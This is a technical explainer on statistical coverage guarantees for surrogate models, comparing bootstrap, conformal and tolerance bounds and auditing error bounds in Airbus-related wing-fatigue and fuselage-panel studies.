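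Sorting the errors and counting gives a confidence interval for a percentile without any resampling. If the errors are independent draws from one continuous distribution, each has a 95% chance of falling below the true 95th percentile, so the number that do follows a binomial distribution. With 100 errors, that number is between 90 and 99 with probability 98.3%, so the true percentile lies between the 90th and 100th smallest errors with 98.3% confidence. Because ranks are whole numbers, the analyst can't get exactly 95% and chooses the ranks that leave at most a 2.5% chance of missing the percentile on each side.

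For a median, the bootstrap comes close to this exact interval. Hesterberg notes that the two intervals' endpoints are typically the same data points or neighbouring ones. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2024), in *On the Assessment of Bootstrap Intervals for Samples of Fixed Size*, calculated how often a nominal 95% bootstrap interval contains the true median of a symmetric distribution. With 5,000 resamples, it does so 92.9% of the time for samples of 31 and 94.9% of the time for samples of 301. They also show that very small samples limit how often the interval can contain the median. With five values, there is a 6.25% chance that all of them fall on the same side of the median, and then no resample can reach it.

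The match is worse in the tail. For 100 errors, the bootstrap interval from the 89th to the 98th smallest contains the true 95th percentile only 87.7% of the time, and for 39 errors only 85%, mainly because the upper end is too low. All 39 errors fall below the true percentile about 14% of the time, so the exact 95% interval with equal tails has no finite upper end. A finite upper end requires at least 72 errors, or 59 if an engineer wants only an upper limit with 95% confidence.

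### Three bounds from 100 errors

For 100 calibration errors and a 95% target, the table compares the bootstrap mean, the upper end of the bootstrap interval, the conformal bound and the exact upper limit from the binomial calculation.

| Bound | Position in the sorted list | Marginal coverage | Chance that it reaches the true 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap mean | weighted average, mostly of the 91st to 98th | depends on the errors | depends on the errors |
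| Conformal | 96th | 95.0% | 56% |
| Bootstrap upper end | 98th | 97.0% | 88% |
| Exact upper limit, 95% confidence | 99th | 98.0% | 96% |

Of the three main candidates, only the conformal bound has a finite-sample guarantee of its intended 95% marginal coverage. The guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, which is why the bound is below the true percentile in 44% of them.

The bootstrap mean has no such guarantee. Its marginal coverage is 93.6% if the errors are evenly spread and 94.2% if they are exponential, and heavier tails raise it further. For the fatigue study, with at most 152 calibration errors, the loss of coverage is likely to be about one percentage point or less. That is small compared with the uncertainty from the limited test set, but 95% is still only the approximate coverage to expect from the 13.5% bound.

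The upper end of the bootstrap interval is more conservative than 95% marginal coverage requires. But the upper end of a 95% interval should reach the true percentile 97.5% of the time, and this one does so only 88% of the time. An engineer who wants high confidence in one particular bound can instead use the 99th smallest error as a tolerance bound, which covers at least a stated share of cases with a stated confidence.

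### The other bootstrap: refitting the surrogate

Some engineers use "bootstrap" for a different procedure. They resample the training cases instead of the calibration errors, fit a new surrogate to each resample, and take percentiles of the surrogates' predictions for a new case. The resulting interval measures how much the prediction depends on the particular training sample.

The bootstrap interval can miss errors that all the refitted surrogates share. Hesterberg gives the example of a straight line fitted to curved data, where the resampled lines all cluster around the original line and the bootstrap detects no bias. A surrogate that is too simple for the physics can therefore get a narrow interval around the wrong value.

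Hatstatt, Zhu and Sudret (2026) compared this bootstrap with conformal methods in *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions*. They used two standard test functions, the three-input Ishigami function and an eight-input model of water flow through a borehole. A polynomial chaos expansion is a surrogate that sums polynomial terms, with coefficients fitted to the simulation results. For each function, they fitted a full expansion, with all terms up to a chosen degree, to 200 training points, and a sparse one, with only selected terms, to 40. They repeated every experiment with 100 new training sets and checked coverage on 1,000 further points, for target coverage levels from 50% to 95%.

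They tested full conformal prediction, which retrains the surrogate for every candidate answer, and the jackknife+, which refits it once for each training case, leaving that case out and measuring the error on it. Neither needs a separate calibration set. The jackknife+ has a weaker guarantee of 1 − 2α, so a 90% target guarantees only 80% coverage, although observed coverage is usually close to 90%.

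With 200 training points, the bootstrap intervals were too narrow and their coverage fell well below the target on both functions. With 40 points, average coverage was again too low on the Ishigami function, and coverage on both functions ranged from almost complete to very poor depending on the training set. Both conformal methods had coverage close to the target throughout, and their typical widths were near those of a reference bound calibrated on a million points.

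For the sparse surrogates, full conformal coverage also fell well below its guarantee when the polynomial terms were selected once and only the coefficients were refitted. The selection had used the training cases but not the new one, so the procedure no longer treated them all alike. Repeating the selection restored coverage, but full conformal intervals for 1,000 points then took about six seconds, compared with about one second or less for the jackknife+. The faster version of full conformal prediction used in these tests relies on an approximation, so its good coverage is an empirical result, not a strict guarantee.

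The refitting bootstrap's intervals tended to be wider where the surrogate's actual error was larger. This correlation was weaker for full conformal prediction and close to zero for the jackknife+. An engineer can reasonably use the bootstrap widths to decide where to run the next simulation, even when the intervals contain the true value too rarely.

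## How much can coverage vary when the calibration and test sets are small?

A conformal guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, but the engineer has only one. Nobody can observe the realised coverage, C, of the bound built from that set, but C follows a simple distribution across calibration sets.

### The law of realised coverage

Let F(s) be the share of all possible cases whose error is at most s, and suppose errors vary continuously, so no two are equal. If the bound is the k-th smallest calibration error, the coverage C is the value of F at that error.

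We can replace each calibration error with its value under F, so that an error larger than 90% of all possible errors becomes 0.9. The n new numbers are uniform between 0 and 1, because 10% of errors become 0.1 or less, 20% become 0.2 or less, and so on. The replacement keeps the errors in the same order, so C is the k-th smallest of n uniform random numbers, whatever the surrogate or the distribution of its errors.

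The k-th smallest number is at most c exactly when at least k of the n numbers are at most c. Each number has probability c of meeting that condition, so the count follows a binomial distribution:

P(C ≤ c) = P(at least k successes in n trials, each with probability c)

These are the probabilities of a Beta distribution, C ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k). Its mean, p = k/(n + 1), is the marginal coverage derived from the ranking argument. Its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)/(n + 2)), so halving the spread takes about four times as many calibration cases. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the usual guarantee controls only the mean, while the lower tail determines how often an engineer draws an unfavourable calibration set.

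The derivation assumes independent draws from a single distribution, a stronger condition than exchangeability. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (Hulsman, 2022) shows that when errors can be equal, C is still at least as high as the Beta distribution implies.

In the invented list of 39 wing errors, the 95% bound was the 38th smallest error, so C follows Beta(38, 2). About 41% of such calibration sets produce a bound that covers less than 95% of new parts, and 9% produce one that covers less than 90%. The engineer can't tell from the 39 errors whether theirs is one of these sets.

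Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a 90% target and 100 calibration cases. They drew the absolute errors of an imaginary surrogate from a bell curve, set the conformal bound, and calculated its true coverage from that curve. Over 10,000 repetitions, the coverages matched the Beta distribution. The marginal guarantee places average coverage between 90% and 91%, but they report that around 46% of the bounds cover less than 90% of cases and around 10% cover less than 86%. The exact values from Beta(91, 10) are 45% and 9%.

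With 1,000 calibration cases, 48% of bounds still fall short of 90% coverage, but hardly any fall below 86%. A larger calibration set makes the shortfalls smaller but not much rarer. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 cases as a rough guideline, because realised coverage then typically lies between 88% and 92%.

*A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) raises the same objection for clinical use. The marginal guarantee holds for a calibration set of any size, so it can seem equally reassuring with 20 patients and with 20,000.

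### A minimum coverage with a stated confidence

Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues propose to replace the guarantee about the average with one about the single bound in hand:

P(C ≥ C_min) ≥ 1 − δ

The engineer chooses the lowest acceptable coverage, C_min, and the confidence level, 1 − δ. (Their paper uses α for δ.) A higher rank k gives a larger bound and a higher C, so the engineer needs the smallest k for which the probability that C falls below C_min is at most δ. By the binomial formula, that probability is the chance of at most n − k misses in n trials, each with miss probability 1 − C_min.

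For 100 calibration errors and a C_min of 95%, the candidates are:

| Rank of the bound | Calibration errors above it | Chance that C is below 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 96th (conformal) | 4 | 43.6% |
| 97th | 3 | 25.8% |
| 98th | 2 | 11.8% |
| 99th | 1 | 3.7% |
| 100th | 0 | 0.6% |

For 95% confidence, the engineer needs the 99th smallest error, which is also the exact upper limit in the earlier comparison of bounds computed from 100 errors.

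The paper's equation for finding the rank has a misprint that affects anyone coding the method from it. The equation sets the Beta distribution function at C_min equal to 1 − δ, but the guarantee and a formula in the paper's appendix require it to be δ or less. With 100 cases, the printed equation selects the 92nd smallest error, which has a 6% chance of reaching 95% coverage. The mistake is probably only in the text, because the paper's plots show the new bounds with higher coverage than the conformal ones, as they should.

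An engineer can also do the reverse calculation and find C_min for an existing conformal bound. C_min is the value that C falls below with probability δ. According to Hulsman's tables, an ordinary 95% conformal bound from 100 cases has at least 91.1% coverage with 95% confidence. This minimum rises to 93.8% with 1,000 cases and 94.6% with 10,000.

If the intervals are too wide, Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues suggest slightly lowering C_min or the confidence level. With small calibration sets, a slight change may have no effect because the bound can only move by whole ranks. At n = 100, the bound remains the 99th smallest error if the confidence is cut from 95% to 90%, or if C_min is cut from 95% to 94%. At 95% confidence, a C_min of 93% allows the 98th, 92% the 97th, and 91% the 96th, which is the conformal bound again. Zwart (2026), in *Conformal Tradeoffs*, treats the choice the same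 way for binary classifiers. His correction takes the requested coverage and confidence and returns the least conservative rank that satisfies both.

### Tolerance bounds and Wilks's rule

Statisticians have known this guarantee since the 1940s as a tolerance bound. In the simplest case, the bound is the largest of the n errors. Then C falls below c only if all n errors lie in the lowest share c of the distribution, which has probability cⁿ. For c = 0.95, this probability is 0.051 when n = 58 and 0.048 when n = 59, so 59 is the fewest errors for which the largest covers at least 95% of cases with 95% confidence. Engineers call this Wilks's rule, and some regulators rely on it.

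Hulsman traces the theory to a 1941 paper by Samuel Wilks, who showed that the coverage of an interval between two ranked observations doesn't depend on the distribution they came from. Abraham Wald extended the result to several variables in 1943, and John Tukey extended it to regions of any shape in 1947. Other work of the period removed the assumption that the data are continuous.

The link to machine learning came much later. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, showed that split conformal prediction amounts to Wilks's method applied to scores. Once training is over, the surrogate is fixed, and its errors on the calibration set are an ordinary sample of numbers. He derived the binomial condition above, along with a simpler formula that needs no binomial table:

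C_min = 1 − α − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

This formula gives a safe but loose lower bound on coverage. For a 95% conformal bound from 100 cases, it guarantees only 82.8% coverage with 95% confidence, while the exact value is 91.1%. Guaranteeing 95% coverage with 95% confidence would take more than 600 calibration cases with this formula, compared with 59 under Wilks's rule.

Machine-learning researchers call such a guarantee "probably approximately correct" (PAC) because it uses one probability to limit the error and another to limit the chance of an unlucky sample. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) extends the idea from coverage across all inputs to coverage at particular inputs.

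A bound set at the 99th smallest of 100 calibration errors has a marginal coverage of 98.0%. Hulsman shows that a bound with 95% coverage at 95% confidence, built by any method, has a marginal coverage of at least 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%. Coverage would be that low only if the 5% of calibration sets that miss the target gave bounds that covered nothing and the rest gave bounds that covered exactly 95%. Rank-based bounds do much better, because those that miss the target usually do so by only a few percentage points.

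The engineer has to fix the rank before looking at the errors. Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, criticise an earlier paper on control systems for letting these settings depend on the calibration data. If the 99th error is huge and the 98th modest, an engineer may decide that 88% confidence is enough and use the 98th, but the stated confidence does not apply when the rank is chosen this way.

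### What the extra confidence costs in width

A higher rank means a wider interval, and how much wider depends on the tail of the error distribution. The table gives the average size of the two bounds over many calibration sets of 100, for four kinds of error.

| Distribution of the errors | 96th smallest (conformal) | 99th smallest (tolerance) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 3% |
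| Bell curve, signs removed | 2.00 | 2.41 | 20% |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 3.10 | 4.19 | 35% |
| Heavy-tailed (share above x is 1/x²) | 4.85 | 8.87 | 83% |

The tolerance bound widens intervals most for surrogates with rare but very large errors, such as Lacasa and colleagues' fuselage-panel network. It also varies more from one calibration set to the next because it depends on the second-largest error. For exponential errors, its standard deviation is 0.80, compared with 0.46 for the conformal bound.

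The gap between the tolerance bound and the conformal bound shrinks quickly with more calibration data. With 1,000 calibration cases, the tolerance bound for 95% coverage is the 962nd smallest error and the conformal bound is the 951st. If the errors are exponential, the tolerance bound is on average only 8% larger. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues show that the two ranks converge as n grows, so an engineer with plenty of calibration data can have the stronger guarantee with only a slightly larger bound.

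### Measuring coverage on a test set

The Beta law describes the coverage to expect from a bound before testing it, and a test set then gives direct evidence about that bound. Once the bound is fixed, each independent test case falls inside its interval with probability C, so the number covered out of m test cases follows a binomial distribution.

Clopper and Pearson showed in 1934 how to turn such a count into a confidence interval. Suppose x of the m test cases fall inside their prediction intervals. For a 95% confidence interval, the lower limit is the value of C at which the probability of x or more covered cases is 2.5%, and the upper limit is the value at which the probability of x or fewer is 2.5%. If 95 of 100 test cases are covered, the confidence interval runs from 88.7% to 98.4%. The range of 88.25% to 98.69% in the fatigue study is an interval of this type.

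The common textbook method instead adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, as if the observed coverage followed a bell curve. That works well for proportions near one half and badly for the high coverages that matter here:

| Covered, out of 100 | Clopper–Pearson | Bell-curve approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 88.7% to 98.4% | 90.7% to 99.3% |
| 98 | 93.0% to 99.8% | 95.3% to 100.7% |
| 100 | 96.4% to 100% | 100% to 100% |

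The approximation allows coverage above 100% in the second row. In the third, it implies that a bound with no misses in 100 cases will never miss. It also puts the lower limit too high in every row, which is dangerous because it overstates the lowest plausible coverage. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues prefer Clopper–Pearson for this reason.

The Clopper–Pearson interval is conservatively valid in Coppola and Mazo's terms, meaning that it contains the true proportion at least 95% of the time, whatever that proportion is. It is somewhat wider as a result, because counts are whole numbers and the method rounds in the cautious direction. An engineer who cares only about the lower limit can put the whole 5% error probability on that side, which raises the limit from 88.7% to 89.8% when 95 of 100 cases are covered.

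Coppola and Mazo wrote their paper because several studies of control systems had used Vovk's result to bound the probability that a system ends up in an unsafe state, which is a job for this kind of interval. In their example, an unsafe outcome scores 1, a safe one scores 0, and the calibration set contains one of each. With their settings, the conformal method predicts "safe" for the next case, and Vovk's theorem gives a confidence of E² that coverage is at least 1 − E. One might then conclude that the unsafe rate is at most E, with confidence E².

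The conclusion that the unsafe rate is at most E can be false every time the method predicts "safe". If the true unsafe rate is above E, "safe" always has less than the stated coverage. The method still satisfies the theorem because it predicts "safe or unsafe" when both calibration cases are unsafe, and that prediction is always right. These uninformative predictions count as successes toward the confidence level. An engineer who wants to limit a failure rate should count failures and use a Clopper–Pearson bound.

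For bounds on a continuous error, though, Vovk noted that the two calculations are nearly the same. The 96th of 100 calibration errors has four errors above it, and its assured coverage of 91.1% is exactly the one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit for a test in which four of 100 cases miss. So if the calibration and test cases come from the same source, the test set adds little to what the Beta law already provides. Its main use is to check that assumption, which Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues warn that real data seldom satisfy perfectly.

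### Both sources of variation together

Before either data set exists, two things are uncertain: how good the bound will be, and how many test cases will happen to fall inside it. The number covered then follows a beta-binomial distribution, which is a binomial whose success probability is itself drawn from Beta(k, n + 1 − k). With p = k/(n + 1) as before, the variance of the observed coverage is:

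p(1 − p)/(n + 2) × (n + m + 1)/m

With 100 calibration cases, 84 test cases and a 95% target, the calibration set alone would contribute a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points in coverage, and the test set alone 2.4. Variances add, so the combined standard deviation is √(2.1² + 2.4²), or 3.2 points.

This scatter occurs even when the procedure works perfectly. Observed coverage falls below 90% (75 or fewer of the 84 cases) about 7% of the time and is 91.7% or less (77 or fewer) about 18% of the time. The intervals cover all 84 cases in about one trial in 22. A single result of 92% or 100% is therefore weak evidence that anything is wrong with the method.

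Enlarging only one of the two sets soon stops reducing the variation in coverage. Even with a million test cases, the 2.1 points from calibration would remain. Hatstatt and colleagues use this remaining variation to compare methods. Full conformal prediction has no Beta law of its own, so they look for the calibration set size at which the split method would have the same spread in coverage.

Marques (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, derives the beta-binomial law from ranks alone. He assumes exchangeability rather than independence, so the law also applies when a fleet of fixed size is split between calibration and testing. His proof also shows that if the bound is the k-th smallest of n calibration errors and x of m test cases fall inside it, the next case is covered with probability (k + x)/(n + m + 1). If the bound is the 96th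 smallest of 100 errors and 75 of 84 test cases are covered, that probability is 171/185, or 92.4%, which lies between the 95% expected before testing and the 89% observed in the test.

An engineer can also repeat the split into calibration and test cases. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend pooling the errors, shuffling and splitting them at least 100 times, and averaging the observed coverages. The average should be close to k/(n + 1) for any list of errors without ties, because shuffling makes every ordering equally likely. The check can therefore expose a mistake in the code but can't show that future parts will resemble the ones in the pool.

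Their printed code has a misplaced bracket that rounds the percentile level up to 100%, so the bound is always the largest calibration error. With 1,000 calibration cases and a 90% target, average coverage would be 99.9%, and the engineer would know to look for an error.

In a spam-filter experiment on real data, Vovk aimed for 5% errors and ran one version of the method with eight random seeds. The error rates ranged from 3.4% to 6.5% and averaged 5.1%. Reporting only the best or worst run would have given quite a different impression of the method.

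### How many calibration cases are enough

Marques calculates that, for a 95% target, 29 calibration cases keep C within five percentage points of the target with 95% probability. Keeping it within one point takes 1,806 cases, and half a point takes 7,278. The five-point tolerance takes so few because coverage can't exceed 100%, so only the lower side needs controlling.

For safety, only coverage below the target matters, and the tolerance calculation quantifies that risk. With the smallest calibration set that works, the bound is the largest calibration error. Using the second- or third-largest error gives a steadier bound but requires more data.

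These counts apply to each bound separately. An engineer who wanted 95% coverage with 95% confidence at each of the 38 wing locations in the fatigue study would need 38 × 59 = 2,242 calibration cases. Even then, the engineer could still expect about two of the 38 bounds to cover less than 95%.

The table compares the smallest set that gives a finite conformal bound with the sets needed for 95% confidence.

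| Coverage | Conformal minimum, with its chance of reaching the coverage | 95% confidence, largest error | 95% confidence, second largest | 95% confidence, third largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 (61%) | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 19 (62%) | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 99 (63%) | 299 | 473 | 628 |

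## Did the bounds reach 95% coverage in studies of aircraft structures?

Yes, observed coverage was within a quarter of a percentage point of the 95% target in both studies that researchers in Madrid carried out with Airbus. The fuselage study provides much stronger evidence because it tested its bounds on thousands of cases, while the wing study probably used 84.

### Reserve factors for fuselage panels

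The fuselage surrogate takes 26 inputs describing the panel's geometry and the loads inside the structure. It predicts six reserve factors, one for each way a panel can fail under stress. Lacasa and colleagues note that the aeronautical sector has no clear definition of a certifiable way to validate a surrogate. They use the fuselage surrogate to illustrate a general ten-step method, in which engineers can return to earlier steps to refine the model.

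Lacasa and colleagues set the error bound by bootstrapping and then checked it on held-out cases. Three of their bootstrap intervals for the coverage contain 95%: 94.63% to 95.44%, 94.77% to 95.56%, and 94.68% to 95.09%.

A million test cases would have given a much narrower interval, about ±0.04 points. If the width comes only from sampling the test cases, the first two intervals correspond to about 11,000 cases each and the third to about 44,000. The coverage checks therefore probably used subsets of the full test set. These subsets are still large enough to rule out a shortfall of even one percentage point among the sampled cases.

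The result is weak evidence about the network, though. With sets this large, coverage is within a few tenths of a percentage point of the target for any surrogate, if both sets come from the same source.

The number of outputs could mislead an engineer who copies the method. If each of the six reserve factors has its own interval with 95% coverage, all six could fall inside their intervals for as few as 70% of panels. The share would be 73.5% if the misses were independent. This combined figure matters because a panel fails in whichever way comes first.

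The paper also wrongly describes the intersection of several intervals for the same prediction as the most conservative choice. The intersection is the least cautious option, because it is never wider than the narrowest interval. If two intervals each miss 5% of cases, their intersection can miss 10%. The cautious choice is the range that contains all the intervals.

### From flight parameters to fatigue life in three stages

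The wing study had far less data and a longer chain of predictions. Ladrón and colleagues first tried to replace the whole calculation with one neural network, but its training stalled, and it would also have been hard to interpret. They instead split the task into three stages, each with an output that engineers can compare with the traditional calculation.

The first stage predicts stresses at 38 wing locations. While the aircraft taxis, stress depends mainly on the weight of fuel in the wing, so a separate quadratic formula in fuel weight is enough for each location. In flight, air loads matter too. One network predicts the stress in steady flight and the extra stress from a standard manoeuvre, gust and turn for all locations, using a location code and six of the 12 flight parameters (flap setting, altitude, airspeed, aircraft mass, fuel weight and thrust).

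The second stage converts stresses into damage. It averages the predicted stresses over the mission, weighting each segment by its duration, and feeds the averages to two more networks. One predicts the damage per flight caused by the large ground-to-air cycle, and the other predicts the damage caused by gusts and manoeuvres. Both networks also receive the stress-concentration value, the flight time and the number of flights the data are based on, which ranges from 800 to 13,000 depending on the mission.

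The third stage needs no learning, because Miner's rule turns the two kinds of damage into a life.

| Stage | Model | Output | Mean relative error on test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, on the ground | 38 quadratic formulas | Stress while taxiing | 0.04% |
| 1, in flight | One network | Four stresses in each segment | 0.48% to 1.17% |
| 2 | One network | Damage from the ground-to-air cycle | 8.12% |
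| 2 | One network | Damage from gusts and manoeuvres | 9.49% |
| 3 | Miner's rule | Fatigue life | 11.37% |

The stress predictions are very good, and most of the error enters when the networks turn stress into damage. Training data are also scarce at that step, as the two damage networks had only 621 and 533 cases.

### A few long-lived parts dominate the average error

The errors in fatigue life depend heavily on which parts the average includes. Ladrón and colleagues give the figures for all test cases and again for true lives between 1,000 and one million flights:

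| Relative error in life | All lives | Lives from 1,000 to 1,000,000 flights |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 11.37% | 3.99% |
| Standard deviation | 39.48% | 4.03% |
| Median | 3.60% | 2.88% |
| 75th percentile | 9.02% | 5.34% |
| Maximum | 424.89% | 17.65% |

The median hardly changes between the columns, but the mean falls by almost two thirds. The worst of the 121 test cases alone adds 3.5 percentage points to the mean of 11.37%, which would be 7.9% without it.

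The large errors were mostly at lightly stressed locations with very long lives. Errors were also larger where holes and notches magnify the stress least, because the stress there is also low. The error at location 15 was too large to fit on the paper's chart. This pattern is partly deliberate, because Ladrón and colleagues trained the damage networks to minimise absolute error, which gives more weight to heavily damaged parts.

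### Reconstructing the test: 80 of 84 cases

Ladrón and colleagues report that their 13.50% bound had an observed coverage of 95.24%, with a confidence interval of 88.25% to 98.69%. They do not state the number of test cases, but it can be calculated.

The fraction 20/21 is 95.24%. Among test sets of up to 121 cases, only those with 21, 42, 63, 84 or 105 cases can give a coverage that rounds to this figure. The width of the interval then separates the candidates, because a larger test set gives a narrower Clopper–Pearson interval:

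| Test cases | Covered | Clopper–Pearson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 63 | 60 | 86.7% to 99.0% |
| 84 | 80 | 88.25% to 98.69% |
| 105 | 100 | 89.2% to 98.4% |

80 covered cases is the only count out of 84 that reproduces the published interval to two decimal places. At a miss rate of 11.75%, the probability of four or fewer misses in 84 cases is 2.5%, which gives the lower limit of 88.25%. At a miss rate of 1.31%, the probability of four or more misses is 2.5%, which gives the upper limit of 98.69%.

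A bootstrap interval would not fit, because every resampled coverage would be a whole number of 84ths, and 88.25% falls between 74/84 (88.10%) and 75/84 (89.29%). Clopper–Pearson is also the interval that Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues, from the same group, prefer. The count of 84 is a reconstruction that Ladrón and colleagues do not publish, but a wrong count would be very unlikely to fit their figures.

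### What 84 cases can show

The bound covered 80 of 84 cases, so its realised coverage is very unlikely to be as low as 85% but could be 90%. A bound that covers 90% of parts would cover at least 80 in about 7% of such tests, and one that covers 98% would cover 80 or fewer in about 9%. The test therefore cannot distinguish 90% coverage from 98%.

The test also cannot show that coverage is at least 95%. Showing this from the test alone, with 95% confidence, would require no misses in 84 cases. A bound with exactly 95% coverage would meet that requirement only 1.3% of the time, and one with 99% coverage would meet it only 43% of the time. With 80 of 84 cases covered, the one-sided lower limit on coverage is 89.4% at 95% confidence.

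The size of the misses is more reassuring than their number. No error in this range of lives was above 17.65%, so the four missed cases had errors between 13.5% and 17.65%. If the worst was an overprediction and the surrogate had predicted 20,000 flights, the true life would have been about 17,000 flights, roughly 300 below the lower limit of 17,300 in the interval as Ladrón and colleagues state it. A miss by 300 flights matters much less than a miss by 10,000, but coverage counts both the same. Four misses are too few, though, to show how bad the worst errors in a large fleet would be.

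### An audit of the procedure

The test result depends on how Ladrón and colleagues built the bound and chose the cases, and several of those choices weaken it.

Tuning the networks on the calibration cases probably didn't shrink the bound much, because the networks are small and a team tuning by hand can't have tried thousands of variants. A very large effect would have shown up in the test cases, but a loss of two or three percentage points of coverage could easily have gone unnoticed.

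The bound applies only to true lives between 1,000 and one million flights, and nobody can check whether a new part falls in that range. The split set aside 152 combinations of location, mission and stress concentration for testing. Removing extreme and unrealistic values left 121, and the restriction on life left 84. If that count is right, the 37 cases removed by the life restriction had a mean error of 28%. The restriction also excludes lives under 1,000 flights, which would be the most urgent, although the paper's discussion mentions only long lives as a reason for it.

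Each location-mission pair contributes up to four cases, one for each stress-concentration value. All four use the same predicted stresses, so if the stresses are wrong, all four lives are likely to be wrong in the same direction. The 84 cases come from at least 21 and at most 38 pairs. At the extreme, if the four cases always succeed or fail together, the test amounts to 20 successes in 21 trials, and the confidence interval runs from 76.2% to 99.9%. The correct interval is somewhere between that one and the published one.

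Each mission tested at one location was also a training mission at about 26 of the other 37, because the random draw was separate for each location. The damage networks can even identify the mission from the number of flights and the flight time, which have only a few possible values and are the same for a given mission at every location. The test therefore measures accuracy on new combinations of missions and locations that were already in the training data.

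That is easier than predicting a new mission, which is a large part of what Airbus wants from such tools. *A Digital Equivalent Development for Fatigue and Damage Tolerance in Aircraft Structures* (Zaplana Manzano, Romero Arana and Gómez-Escalonilla, 2020) describes an Airbus Defence & Space project to certify an aircraft for a whole region of usage instead of one specific usage. In the wing study, Mission A had unusual altitudes and masses in some segments, and its mean error for steady-flight stress was 1.12%, against 0.60% to 0.79% for the other six missions. This suggests that unusual missions may be harder to predict. A more relevant test would leave out one mission at every location, train on the other six, and repeat this for all seven.

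The 13.5% bound is a bootstrap mean with no finite-sample guarantee, and it comes from few errors. The network for the main source of damage had 125 validation cases, of which about 87 had lives in the chosen range if the share was the same as in the test set. The conformal rule would have used the 84th smallest of those 87 errors as the bound. A bound with 95% coverage at 95% confidence would have been the largest error. If the calibration errors looked like the test errors, that stronger bound would have been roughly 18%, and the lower limit for a prediction of 20,000 flights would have dropped from about 17,600 to about 17,000. This seems a small reduction for a much better guarantee.

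The 13.5% is a fraction of the true life. Applying it to the predicted life instead gives an interval of 0.865 to 1.135 times the prediction, while the correct interval is 0.881 to 1.156 times. The mistake is conservative for short lives because it makes the lower bound too low.

Only the last of these six problems clearly makes the result safer. The others either make the bound too tight or make 84 cases look like more evidence than they are.

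### How similar were the training and test cases?

After training the models, Ladrón and colleagues also checked whether the test set resembled the training set. They compared the distribution of each input in the two sets and looked for test cases that were suspiciously close to a training case or unusually far from all of them.

Ladrón and colleagues compared the distributions of ten variables in the two sets using standard two-sample tests, where a low p-value means that a difference this large would rarely arise by chance if both sets came from the same source. Eight variables, including fatigue life, passed at the usual 5% level. The number of flights and the flight time failed, both with p = 0.001. Ladrón and colleagues accept the split anyway, because the values of both variables cover a similar range in the two sets.

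The conclusion is reasonable, and the two failures may be less serious than they look. The mission fixes both variables, so the test in effect compares the mix of missions, and it counts each pair of location and mission up to four times. The chi-squared statistic grows in proportion to the number of cases, so if each pair counted once, the same imbalance across seven missions would give a p-value of roughly 0.5. Passing the other tests is weak evidence too, since tests on 121 cases can miss moderate differences. None of the tests covered combinations of inputs, where gaps in the data are more likely.

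The distance check flagged 11 of the 121 test cases:

| Test cases | Number | Mean relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Too close to the training data | 3 (2.5%) | 0.76% |
| Isolated from the training data | 8 (6.6%) | 10.21% |

The three close cases make the surrogate look better than it is, but they are too few to change the coverage much. Even if all three were among the 80 covered cases, removing them would leave 77 of 81 covered, or 95.1%.

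The isolated cases have a mean error nearly three times the median of all test cases, although it is slightly below the overall mean of 11.37%, which a few very large errors inflate. A new mission would probably produce a much higher share of isolated cases than 6.6%, and the 13.5% bound would leave little room if their average error was already 10%.

This split would also have failed the fuselage study's standard. Lacasa and colleagues accept a split only if at least 95% of the test cases are neither too close nor isolated, and in the wing study only 110 of 121 (90.9%) met that condition. Ladrón and colleagues say they follow the earlier paper's method, yet call the split adequate. A better split may have been hard to make with only seven missions to divide, but the threshold is meant to catch splits like this one.

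### A complement to the standard analysis

The main stated limits of the wing study are that it covers only wing components, because those were the data available, and that all the wing locations are made of the same material. Ladrón and colleagues expect the method to extend to other materials and to structures such as the fuselage and the stabilisers. They also want better stress models and intervals whose width depends on the inputs, and they suggest training the networks with a loss function that penalises overpredicted lives more than underpredicted ones.

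They also acknowledge that Miner's rule, the source of the "true" lives, simplifies how loads interact and how metal deforms permanently, and the error bound doesn't cover the error from these simplifications.

The reference lives also have sampling error, because they depend on the average damage per flight over a limited number of flights, and damage varies a lot between flights. For one mission with about 1,300 flights, the paper's bootstrap interval for the average damage is only about ±1.5%. For another case with about 800 flights, the published variation implies roughly ±7%. That is about half the 13.5% bound, so for some missions a noticeable part of the measured error may be noise in the reference value.

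Ladrón and colleagues argue for using the pipeline alongside traditional methods because it saves simulations and staff time and is accurate for short and medium lives, where design decisions are critical. The results support this for comparing known missions. The typical error at those lives is around 3%, which makes the predictions useful to an engineer who wants to know which of two missions wears out a wing location faster. If the predicted life is close to an inspection limit, or the mission is unlike the seven in the data, the engineer can still run the full chain of simulations. Used this way, a missed interval only wastes some planning effort, because safety decisions still rest on the standard analysis.

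## How close does coverage come to the target for other surrogates?

Many surrogates predict a whole physical field, such as the height of a wave at every point of a grid over many time steps. One input then produces thousands or millions of outputs, and the developers have to decide whether "covered" refers to each output separately or to all of them together. Most studies use separate coverage for each output, which is much easier to achieve.

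### Physical simulations, calibrated cell by cell

Gopakumar, Gray and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification of Surrogate Models using Conformal Prediction*, calibrated a separate conformal bound for each cell, their term for the value of one variable at one place and time. A surrogate with 32,670 outputs therefore got 32,670 bounds. They then averaged the observed coverage over all cells and test runs.

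The surrogates ranged from a one-dimensional equation with 32 outputs to a regional weather model with more than 20 million. The target was always 90%, and observed coverage was between 89.2% and 94.9%. Most experiments used about 1,000 calibration runs.

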